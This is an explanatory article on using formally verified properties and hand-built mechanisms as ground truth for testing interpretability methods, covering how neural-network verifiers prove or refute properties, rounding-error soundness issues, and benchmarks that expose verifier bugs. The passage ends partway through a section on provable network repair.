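# Formally verified properties as ground truth for testing interpretability methods

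## What is tested, and what counts as ground truth?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the steps that the finished network follows, so researchers have built many methods for working them out afterwards. They use these methods to conclude, for example, that a particular word in the input mattered, that certain components do a comparison, or that a pattern of activity represents the colour blue. Such conclusions are much harder to check than to reach, because for an ordinary trained network nobody knows the right answer.

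For some small networks, a computer can prove statements that hold for every input in a stated range, which is called formal verification. For others, someone deliberately built in the internal procedure. In both cases, the answer doesn't come from the interpretability method, so it can serve as ground truth for testing that method. But the answer may be about what the network does, what happens when someone changes part of it, or which algorithm it runs, and proving one of these often doesn't prove the others.

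### What a small network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. The number a neuron produces on a particular input is its activation. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so most of what makes a network interesting and hard to analyse comes from nonlinearities like the kink in ReLU.

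Here is a complete network that takes two numbers, a and b, and returns the larger:

out = b + ReLU(a − b)

The network has one neuron, with weights 1 and −1, and a direct connection that carries b to the output. Given a = 7 and b = 2, the neuron produces 5 and the output is 2 + 5 = 7. Given a = 3 and b = 5, the difference is −2, ReLU turns it into 0, and the output is 5 + 0 = 5.

The direct connection has a counterpart in the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Components read from this stream and add their results back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

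h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream. Attn is a set of attention heads, each of which computes how relevant the other positions are to the current one and copies over a weighted mix of their information. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. Apart from a rescaling step, the final stream is the sum of the starting numbers and everything the components added, so researchers can talk about the contribution of a single head. These contributions are not independent, though, because later components depend on what earlier ones added.

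### Mechanisms, circuits and interventions

A network's mechanism is the series of internal steps that turns an input into an output. The maximum network, for example, subtracts b from a, replaces a negative result with zero, and then adds b. A network can also be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. Identifying a circuit does not necessarily explain what each component does.

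Barez and colleagues' survey describes a well-known case in which researchers have both the circuit and its mechanism. Given the sequence A B C A B, a small transformer predicts C. The circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. In the mechanism, one kind writes information about each token into the position after it, and the other uses that information to find the token that followed B last time.

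The simplest way researchers test such claims is ablation, in which they replace a component's activation and record what happens to the output. In the maximum network, setting the neuron to zero leaves out = b. Researchers can also set the neuron to its average activation, which is about 1.67 if a and b range evenly over 0 to 10. The output is then b + 1.67 whatever a is, which is nearly always wrong.

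*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) defines an interchange intervention as running the network on one input, the base, while giving a chosen component the activation it would have had on another input, the source. If the base is (3, 5) and the source is (7, 1), the neuron's activation on the source is 6, so the output is 5 + 6 = 11.

This odd result shows that one intervention can distinguish two hypotheses that another cannot. Suppose someone proposes that the neuron is a flag that only signals whether a is the larger number, and that the rest of the network uses that signal to pick a or b. Zeroing the neuron makes the network output b, which fits this hypothesis. But moving the flag from (7, 1) to (3, 5) should make the network pick a and output 3. It outputs 11 instead, as we would expect if the neuron carries the amount by which a exceeds b.

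*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for large models, usually called activation patching, as three runs. The first uses the original prompt, and the second uses an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal. The third repeats one of these runs but replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other. Putting an altered value into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the original value into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. The choice of prompts limits what patching can show. If the prompts ask for the capitals of France and Italy, patching can locate what makes the answer Paris rather than Rome, but not what makes the answer a city, because both prompts ask for a city.

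Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely the remaining parts match the full network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to treat this score as ground truth. Ablation gives the remaining parts inputs unlike those they had in the intact network, and a circuit can score well by handling these unusual inputs. The paper compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automated methods on four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit that scored better on a common faithfulness measure reproduced the model's answers less well on unseen prompts. The test on unseen prompts also relies on ablation, so some of these misrankings probably reflect flaws in both measures. Still, restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent misrankings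 chosen for study, which suggests that the altered inputs cause a good share of them.

### The methods under test

Input attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Many versions use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. On the input (7, 2), the maximum network has a gradient of 1 for a and 0 for b. These values correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they don't show that b enters the calculation twice, once through the direct connection and once through the neuron, and that the two effects cancel out.

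Circuit discovery searches for the components or connections that produce a behaviour. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) patches connections one at a time and removes those with little effect. Edge attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which takes far less compute but is less exact.

Feature finding looks for patterns in a network's activations that correspond to concepts. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild those activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each direction stands for one thing the original network represents.

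The remaining approach is for a person to work out how the network works by reading its weights and running experiments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses.

Interpretability methods make different kinds of claims. An attribution score is a claim about how outputs depend on inputs, whereas a reverse-engineered algorithm is a claim about every step in between. Ground truth that is suitable for testing one may therefore be useless for testing the other.

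### Three kinds of ground truth

**Proven behaviour.** For all a and b between 0 and 10, the output of the maximum network equals one of its inputs and is at least as large as both. If a ≥ b, the neuron produces a − b and the output is a. If a < b, the neuron produces 0 and the output is b. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which sampling could not do. For networks too large to prove by hand, researchers use programs called verifiers. A verifier is given a set of allowed inputs and a description of a bad output, and must either prove that no allowed input produces the bad output or report that one does (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*).

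A behavioural proof barely constrains the mechanism. The network out = a + ReLU(b − a) has the same property, and so does out = (a + b)/2 + ReLU(a − b)/2 + ReLU(b − a)/2. All three networks agree on every input, but an explanation that fits the mechanism of one is wrong about the other two. The proof can still rule out explanations that have false consequences for behaviour, such as the claim that b does not affect the output anywhere in the range.

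**Proven effects of an intervention.** With the neuron set to zero, the original network is correct exactly when a ≤ b. Its mirror image, out = a + ReLU(b − a), is correct under the same ablation exactly when b ≤ a. The ablation therefore distinguishes two networks that no behavioural test could tell apart. Hadad and colleagues prove statements of this kind for larger networks. They fix the activations outside a circuit and certify that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. They also certify a version in which the outside activations can take any values they could reach on inputs in such a region.

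Proving what a circuit does when the rest of the network is frozen gives much stronger evidence than averaging over a few hundred prompts, because the result can't be due to a lucky sample. But the theorem applies only when the rest of the network is frozen, so it leaves open what that intervention means.

One kind of ground truth is a mechanism built into the network. Researchers can write the weights by hand, generate them from a program with a compiler such as Tracr, or train a network under constraints that force it to follow a chosen circuit, as Gupta and colleagues do for the InterpBench collection. They then know which component does each step before they run any interpretability method. Such networks provide the most direct test of a method meant to find algorithms, but they may look quite unlike networks produced by ordinary training.

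Even a built-in mechanism can be described correctly in more than one way. The designer of the maximum network might describe the neuron as "how far a exceeds b, or zero", while another reader might call it "how far b falls short of the maximum". These are the same quantity on every input, because max(a, b) − b = ReLU(a − b). A fair test has to accept both descriptions and reject the flag, so it has to compare descriptions by their predictions rather than their wording.

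### Why human agreement is a weaker standard

Asking people whether an explanation looks right is an alternative to using verified properties, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects what the model did. They argue against human judges because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Human labels for the correct reasoning also fail to measure faithfulness, since they record what the model ought to do. If a model gets the answer wrong, or gets it right for a bad reason, a faithful explanation must include the faulty reasoning.

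Checking whether explanations make people better at a task doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem that researchers approach only through proxies, which can disagree across tasks and models.

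There is good evidence that this problem arises in practice. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features had readability scores similar to those of features from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a real language model but held parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

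Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They generated artificial activations by mixing a few directions at a time from a list of 3,200, then trained four designs of autoencoder on the mixtures. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction score, the usual measure of an autoencoder, is therefore no evidence that it has found most of the true directions. Because the data were synthetic, the test does not show how many features the same autoencoders miss in a language model.

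Circuits that researchers found earlier by hand look like better ground truth, but Gupta and colleagues call human-curated circuits "expensive and possibly unreliable" as a basis for validation. The possible unreliability is the more serious problem. The usual example of a hand-found circuit is the one for indirect object identification in the language model GPT-2 small, where the model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Geng and colleagues did find that this published circuit matched the full model's answers 99% of the time on unseen prompts, so it clearly captures something about the model's behavior.

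Careful researchers have published wrong, or at least incomplete, explanations of networks far smaller than GPT-2. Barez and colleagues describe the example of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements of a set into a third, such as following one shuffle of a pack of cards with another. In 2023 one team explained the learned algorithm using representation theory, a branch of algebra. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. A third team then showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that included them. If a benchmark had used the first explanation as its answer key, it would have penalised a method for finding what the first team missed.

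A hand-found circuit may also be one of several that work equally well. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections but were largely interchangeable in use, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. If one of these had been the published circuit, a test against it would have wrongly penalized a method that returned another. Agreement with earlier human work is therefore decent evidence that a method finds a circuit that works, but much weaker evidence that it finds what the network uses.

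### The case for benchmarks

Sharkey and colleagues think interpretability researchers often treat hypotheses as conclusions. They point to explanations that failed basic checks, convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and rival accounts of the same phenomenon. This is partly because validating a single explanation properly takes a lot of time and careful thought, and every team has had to devise its own tests. A shared benchmark spreads this work across teams and makes it harder to report only the examples on which a method does well. Benchmarks have reliably helped researchers make steady progress in other areas of machine learning.

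Researchers want interpretability benchmarks to provide, among other things, a comparison with ground-truth explanations. ACDC has already been checked this way on a small scale, using a simple model that ran a known algorithm. Larger collections of such models allow finer comparisons. Gupta and colleagues used InterpBench to distinguish the performance of two circuit-discovery methods whose ranking earlier work had left unclear.

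Sharkey and colleagues also acknowledge the main objection, that studying toy models may lead the field to methods that only work on toy models. This seems right. Success on a one-neuron network is weak evidence that a method will work on a language model. Failure is stronger evidence that it won't, but it isn't decisive, because the method could depend on regularities that training produces and a hand-built network lacks. The safest conclusions are about claims of generality. If a method's developers say it finds the parts responsible for a behaviour in any network, one clear failure on a network with a known answer shows that they are wrong.

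More than a year after that review, Barez and colleagues still report that the field lacks widely accepted evaluation standards. They list synthetic tasks with known circuits among the ways forward, but leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth. At least some explanations of the maximum network do, such as that the output is b when the neuron is zero and that the neuron encodes an amount rather than a yes-or-no flag. It is much harder to say whether a network with billions of weights has a single correct description, but a benchmark can be useful without answering that question.

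## How is a property of a small network proved or refuted?

The last section proved a property of the maximum network in two lines, which was only possible because that network has a single neuron. Larger networks need a verifier, and the verifier needs the question in a precise form. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SoundnessBench*, put it this way: given a network, a set C of allowed inputs and a number h(x) computed from the network's output, show that

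h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

Researchers most often verify robustness. Here C contains every input within a small distance ε of a given example, and h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If h(x) is positive throughout C, no change to the example within that distance alters the classification.

Verifiers come at this from the other side and search C for an input with h(x) ≤ 0. Such an input is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the property. A verifier that shows there are none has proved it. (A counterexample doesn't reveal which part of the network caused the failure, which is a separate problem.)

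The maximum network, out = b + ReLU(a − b), is again the example, with a and b each between 0 and 1. The property to prove is out ≤ 1. This is true of any maximum of two such numbers, but a verifier has to prove it from the weights, without the information that the network computes a maximum. The stricter property out ≤ 0.9 is false, and the input a = 1, b = 0 refutes it because the output there is 1.

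### Trying every input

If a and b could only be 0 or 1, four runs of the network would prove or refute the property. Checking every input needs no theory and works on any architecture. It is often feasible for the small transformers in interpretability research because their inputs are tokens. A model that reads two tokens from a vocabulary of 100 has only 10,000 possible inputs.

Numerical inputs are harder to check exhaustively. A computer usually stores them in a 32-bit format, which has about 1.07 billion values between 0 and 1. Checking every value is manageable for a network with one input. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran small one-input networks on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3 to find their largest errors. With two inputs there are about 10^18 pairs, and checking them all at a billion pairs per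 second would take 36 years. Testing a coarser grid is faster but doesn't prove that the property holds at the points in between.

### Solving the network exactly

A ReLU neuron is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Standard linear programming can find the largest value of that sum, so the only difficulty is choosing the states.

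Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron a switch z that must be 0 or 1. In the maximum network, write s for a − b, which lies between −1 and 1, and y for the neuron's output. Four constraints then describe the neuron completely:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ z, y ≤ s + 1 − z

With z = 1, the constraints y ≥ s and y ≤ s force y = s. With z = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y = 0. These constraints are exact, so a solver that maximises b + y under them gets exactly 1, which proves the property.

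Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) reach the same answer by a logical search. They tentatively treat a neuron as on, use linear arithmetic to check whether a counterexample is still possible, and backtrack if it isn't. They also record why a choice failed, so that they can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason. The verifiers Marabou and NeuralSAT work in roughly this way. As Hadad and colleagues note, exact solutions are available when the network, the input set and the output condition are all piecewise linear. The softmax in ordinary attention is not piecewise linear, so transformers usually need the approximate bounds described next.

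### Bounding and splitting

Bound propagation pushes the whole set of inputs through the network at once, layer by layer. The simplest version keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity:

- a − b lies between −1 and 1
- ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1
- b + ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 2

This proves out ≤ 2, which is correct but weaker than what we wanted. Reaching 2 would require b = 1 and a − b = 1, so a would have to be 2. The interval calculation can't rule this out because it treats b and ReLU(a − b) as if they could vary independently.

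Keeping formulas instead of limits recovers some of the lost information. For s between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is never above the line (s + 1)/2. Therefore out ≤ b + (a − b + 1)/2 = (a + b + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. Half of b cancels out, but the bound is still too loose.

Splitting into the same two cases as the proof in the last section shows that the output cannot exceed 1, because out = a if a ≥ b, out = b if a < b, and neither a nor b can exceed 1. The formulas matter here too, because in the case a ≥ b, plain intervals would still add two numbers of up to 1 each and get an upper bound of 2.

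A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neuron states. If it cuts the square of possible (a, b) pairs into small squares of side w, interval bounds give out ≤ 1 + w. Squares of side 0.01 are enough to prove out ≤ 1.01, but no square is small enough to prove out ≤ 1. Even for a simple network, properties that hold with no margin are hard to prove with this kind of method.

Current verifiers combine these techniques. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds, which it tightens by optimisation, and repeated splitting. For smaller networks, it also passes its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

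### Unknown results and the cost of certainty

A verifier can return "unknown" as well as "proved" or "refuted". One that used only interval bounds would return "unknown" for out ≤ 1, because the bounds neither establish the property nor produce a counterexample. A complete verifier, which would always reach an answer given unlimited time, returns "unknown" when it runs out of time. The competition's scoring treats an error as much worse than an unknown. A correct answer earns 10 points, an unknown earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 150.

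An "unknown" result reflects the limits of the verifier and provides no ground truth about the network. Researchers building a test set from verified properties have to leave these cases out, which probably biases the set towards networks that are easy to analyse.

Unknown results are common because, in the worst case, each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of combinations to check. Twenty such neurons give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 10^90. In practice, verifiers avoid most of these because many neurons stay on or stay off over a narrow range of inputs, and verifiers can use good bounds to rule out large groups of combinations together. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 neurons and five inputs. Their first verification took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition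 allowed 116 seconds.

Deciding these properties is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every network. Manino and colleagues give a construction that shows why. For inputs of 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is 1 if either input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "x₁ or x₂". With a few more pieces like this, any Boolean formula can be turned into a ReLU network and a property whose counterexamples are the assignments that make the formula true. A method that quickly verified every such network would therefore quickly solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

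Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but some properties can remain undecided. Ladner and colleagues include a set of image classifiers trained this way. With 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided, including 14% of those for the hardest network.

### Exact arithmetic and the program that runs

The proofs above are about real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Manino and colleagues show how this rounding can make a property fail even when its proof is trivial. Over the real numbers, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

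The maximum network has the same problem. The last section proved that its output is at least as large as both inputs, but this fails in 32-bit arithmetic when a = 0.5 + 3/2^24 and b = 1/2^25. The exact value of a − b falls halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down. Adding b gives another halfway value, which also rounds down, so the program returns a − 1/2^24. The property out ≤ 1 still holds, because the rounding error in a − b is too small to push the final sum up to the next number above 1.

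An error of 0.00000006 rarely matters, but someone can design a network so that it does. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier computed. Computing more precisely during verification doesn't solve this. As *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out, the order of additions affects the rounded result, and that order can vary between machines and even between runs. A proof about the ideal network therefore doesn't cover behaviour that depends on where the network runs. Converting the network between file formats can also change its meaning. *TorchLean* (2026) tries to prevent this by using one formal definition of a network for both running and verifying it.

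The alternative is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. So far this has worked badly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and returned no verdict on the rest.

Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition accepted inputs that violated the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Under that rule, a = 1.00005 and b = 0 could count as refuting out ≤ 1, and a rival tool's valid proof would also be marked correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the allowed set. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof.

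Most interpretability tests can reasonably ignore rounding error. An error of one part in ten million in the program's output does not make an explanation of the maximum network wrong. Rounding does matter when a property holds by a very small margin, so it is safer to leave such properties out of an answer key.

### Who checks the verifier?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists can't be checked as easily. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that verifiers produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first proof checker for neural networks that is itself certified, and judges that verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible. *Proving Termination and Correctness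 of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) verifies one component of a verifier directly, the part of VeRAPAk that divides up the input space.

Few verifiers produce certificates, and the certificates tend to be very large. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks them by 37–82% on average, but they are still large. Verifiers are also becoming more complicated and quicker to write. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

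Developers mostly check verifiers by comparing them with one another, which fails if no tool can find a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues report that in the 2023 competition, Marabou returned proofs for every property in a set of image transformers. No competitor could refute any of the properties, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

SoundnessBench addresses this problem. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to have known counterexamples that verifiers would struggle to find. For each network, they generated random examples. For half of these, they chose a point near the edge of the allowed region around the example and gave it a wrong label. One part of the loss trained the network to misclassify the chosen points, but only by a small margin, because large errors are easier to find, while a competing part trained it to correctly classify inputs produced by repeated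 attacks, including those from up to 300 earlier rounds. In the ablation, training on only the newest attacks left no hidden counterexamples.

They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and kept only the 206 counterexamples that none of these attacks found. Any verifier that reports a proof in one of these cases is wrong.

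Three of the four verifiers certified false properties. α,β-CROWN certified 10 when it split neuron states and 7 when it split inputs, and NeuralSAT certified 10 and 4 respectively. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29, of which 19 were on transformers. The 2024 version of Marabou and the fourth tool, PyRAT, certified none, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable. Neither could handle the transformers, and neither proved any of the ordinary properties on the networks where α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had certified false ones.

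The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a shared library that assumed the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have fixed this. Agreement between two verifiers is much weaker evidence than it seems if they share code.

Passing SoundnessBench is also only limited evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke two verifiers to test the benchmark. In one experiment they shrank the verifiers' bounds. The first false proof appeared only after a reduction of 26–50%, depending on the network and tool, so the benchmark could easily miss a subtler bug.

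### Testing with properties known to be true

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) provides the complementary test by constructing networks that are guaranteed to be robust but are hard to verify. One design exploits the weakness that made interval bounds fail on the maximum network. It uses pairs of neurons with inputs γ + t and γ − t, where γ is a positive constant and t depends on the network's input. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so they can't both be negative, and the larger is at least γ. The design computes the maximum of each pair, a and b, as b + ReLU(a − b). The correct class's score is the smallest of these maxima, and every other class scores 0. The network is therefore robust everywhere, but a verifier that bounds the neurons separately has to consider the impossible case in which both inputs in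 a pair are negative.

Another design starts from an ordinary ReLU network and uses mixed-integer programming to find r*, the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the classification. The robustness property says that no change of size ε or less alters the classification. It is true if ε is below r* and false if ε is above it, so the researchers can set ε as close to r* as they like to make either kind of case.

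They ran five verifiers on 225 robust cases, with ten minutes for each. The table sets their results beside the SoundnessBench counts.

| Verifier | False properties certified (Zhou and colleagues) | True properties "refuted", of 225 (Troxell and colleagues) | True properties proved, of 225 (Troxell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 or 7, depending on splitting | 0 | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4, depending on splitting | 2 | 188 |
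| Marabou | 29 (2023 version), 0 (2024 version) | 5 | 122 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| nnenum | not tested | 1 | 102 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false refutations to numerical tolerance. Several verifiers gave wrong answers when ε was 99.9% of r*, close enough for a small numerical error to look like a change of class.

The 225 answers are not equally certain. Most follow from a short algebraic argument like the one about γ. The 31 cases based on r* depend on a numerical solver. For 22 cases with polynomial networks, the researchers searched for robustness violations from 50 random starting points and found none, which is good evidence of robustness but not a proof.

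The more serious problem appeared in a separate set of cases, where ε was slightly above r* and a counterexample therefore had to exist. One popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name, reported some of these properties as proved. Robustness is refuted if any wrong class can overtake the correct one. The verifier checked the wrong classes in turn, but one of its routines kept only the result for the last. If an early class could overtake the correct one and the last could not, the routine reported no counterexample. The developers have since corrected the error.

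A bug like this would be especially harmful in a test of interpretability methods, because the benchmark could mark a correct explanation wrong. This would happen if a method identified a flaw that makes the network fail on some inputs, but the verifier had certified that the network never fails. The risk is easier to control with small networks, because researchers can often try every input or check the cases by hand. Where they can't, they should at least use two verifiers that don't share a bounding library.

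## Does a proven success or failure show which part of the network is responsible?

A proven success or failure usually doesn't show which part of the network is responsible. Even if a network provably returns the larger of its two inputs, different neurons could be computing the result, and a proven failure can often be repaired equally well in several places. A proof about behaviour can narrow down the responsible parts, but identifying a single one usually also requires knowing what happens under an intervention or how the network was built.

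### The same behaviour from different parts

The three maximum networks in the first section belong to an infinite family. Take two neurons, h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(b − a), and for any number α let

out = αb + (1 − α)a + αh1 + (1 − α)h2

If a ≥ b, then h1 = a − b and h2 = 0, so out = αb + (1 − α)a + α(a − b) = a. If a < b, then h1 = 0 and h2 = b − a, so out = αb + (1 − α)a + (1 − α)(b − a) = b. The output is the maximum for every value of α because h1 − h2 always equals a − b, so the direct connections can make up for any shift of weight from one neuron to the other.

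Removing h1 by setting it to zero lowers the output by αh1. At α = 0 this changes nothing. At α = 1 it makes the output wrong wherever a > b, and at α = 0.5 the error on those inputs is half as large. The importance of h1 therefore ranges from none to complete, although the behavioural proof is the same for every α.

Recording the neurons' activations doesn't show which part is responsible either. On any given input, h1 and h2 each have the same activation for every α, because α affects only the direct connections and the neurons' outgoing weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations would therefore have identical data at α = 0 and α = 1. At α = 0, h1 still carries the exact amount by which a exceeds b, but the output doesn't use it. To tell the networks apart, a method has to use interventions or the weights.

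Some input attribution methods are designed to treat every network in the family alike. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes a requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks that produce the same output for every input must receive identical attributions. This requirement is reasonable for measuring how much each input mattered, but a method that meets it can't show whether h1 or h2 was responsible.

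The proof that the network is accurate to within 0.1 does show that it needs at least one of the two neurons. Without them, the network is a weighted sum of a and b, and every weighted sum, even with a constant added, is wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere on the unit square. (For any such sum f, f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = f(0, 0) + f(1, 1). For the maximum, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so the errors at the four corners must add up to at least 1.) If the network had only one neuron, the proof would show that this neuron is necessary. A proven success can therefore identify a responsible part when the architecture leaves no alternative, but this is probably rare in larger networks.

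A network's architecture and its exact output on every input sometimes determine its weights almost entirely. A verified property reveals much less about the weights, because a property such as out ≤ 1 holds for networks that compute entirely different functions. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) looks for conditions under which the complete function determines the weights, apart from reordering the neurons in a layer and multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by a positive number while dividing its incoming weights by the same number, neither of which changes the function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that some architectures have a sizeable set of weight settings with no further symmetries. Its experiments suggest that such settings become rarer as networks get deeper and more common as they get wider.

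*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example beyond ReLU networks. It compares a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a chain that passes information in only one direction. At a fixed response time, both produce each output with exactly the same probability, so no number of input-output tests at that time can distinguish them. Unlike in the α family, their internal activations differ, and recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

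Ordinary training can produce similar differences. He et al. examined ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, one attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, while in another the smallest sufficient set they found had five. The two models scored 99% and 97%, so the comparison is weaker than one between networks with identical outputs.

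Behaviour is still useful for studying mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that behavioural data are indispensable for coming up with plausible mechanisms, though it accepts that a network's input-output function doesn't show how the network carries it out.

### A failure with several repairs

A failure might seem easier to locate, since something must be wrong somewhere. Consider

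out = b + 0.8 × ReLU(a − b)

with a and b between 0 and 1, and require the output to be within 0.1 of the maximum. If a ≤ b, the output is exactly right. If a > b, it is too low by 0.2(a − b), which exceeds 0.1 exactly when a − b > 0.5. The property therefore fails on a triangle that covers an eighth of the square, and the worst error is 0.2, at a = 1, b = 0.

We now know exactly which inputs the network gets wrong, but that doesn't show that the output weight of 0.8 is responsible. Raising that weight to 1 restores the exact maximum, and so does multiplying both of the neuron's incoming weights by 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The two repaired networks differ only by the rescaling described above and compute the same function, so no test of their behaviour could favour one repair over the other.

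More repairs are possible if the network only has to meet the tolerance. The network has six adjustable numbers, counting the two constants that are currently zero, and adjusting any one of four of them can repair the failure.

| Number | Current value | Values that repair the failure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from a into the neuron | 1 | 1.125 |
| Weight from b into the neuron | −1 | none |
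| Constant inside the neuron | 0 | 0.125 |
| Neuron's output weight | 0.8 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Weight on the direct connection from b | 1 | none |
| Constant added to the output | 0 | 0.1 |

Changing the two weights that multiply b can't help because b = 0 at the worst counterexample. The output weight is the strongest candidate for the faulty one, since only its repair works over a range of values. But this depends partly on the tolerance, and all four repairs would work over a range if the tolerance were 0.12.

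So there is no single faulty weight, but a method is still provably wrong if it names either of the weights on b as a number someone could change to repair the network.

### What a minimal repair locates

Researchers have built tools that repair networks with a guarantee, and many of these look for the smallest sufficient change. That change does not necessarily show where the fault is.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents the best-known approach. A weight leading into a ReLU neuron affects both the size of the neuron's output and the inputs on which it switches on. To separate these effects, the method copies the network into two channels. One keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on, and the other computes the values. Changing one layer of the value channel changes the output on any given input linearly, so linear programming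 can find the smallest change to that layer that meets the specification, or prove that no such change exists. For a whole region of inputs to a ReLU network, it is enough to check the corners of each piece of the region on which the network is linear.

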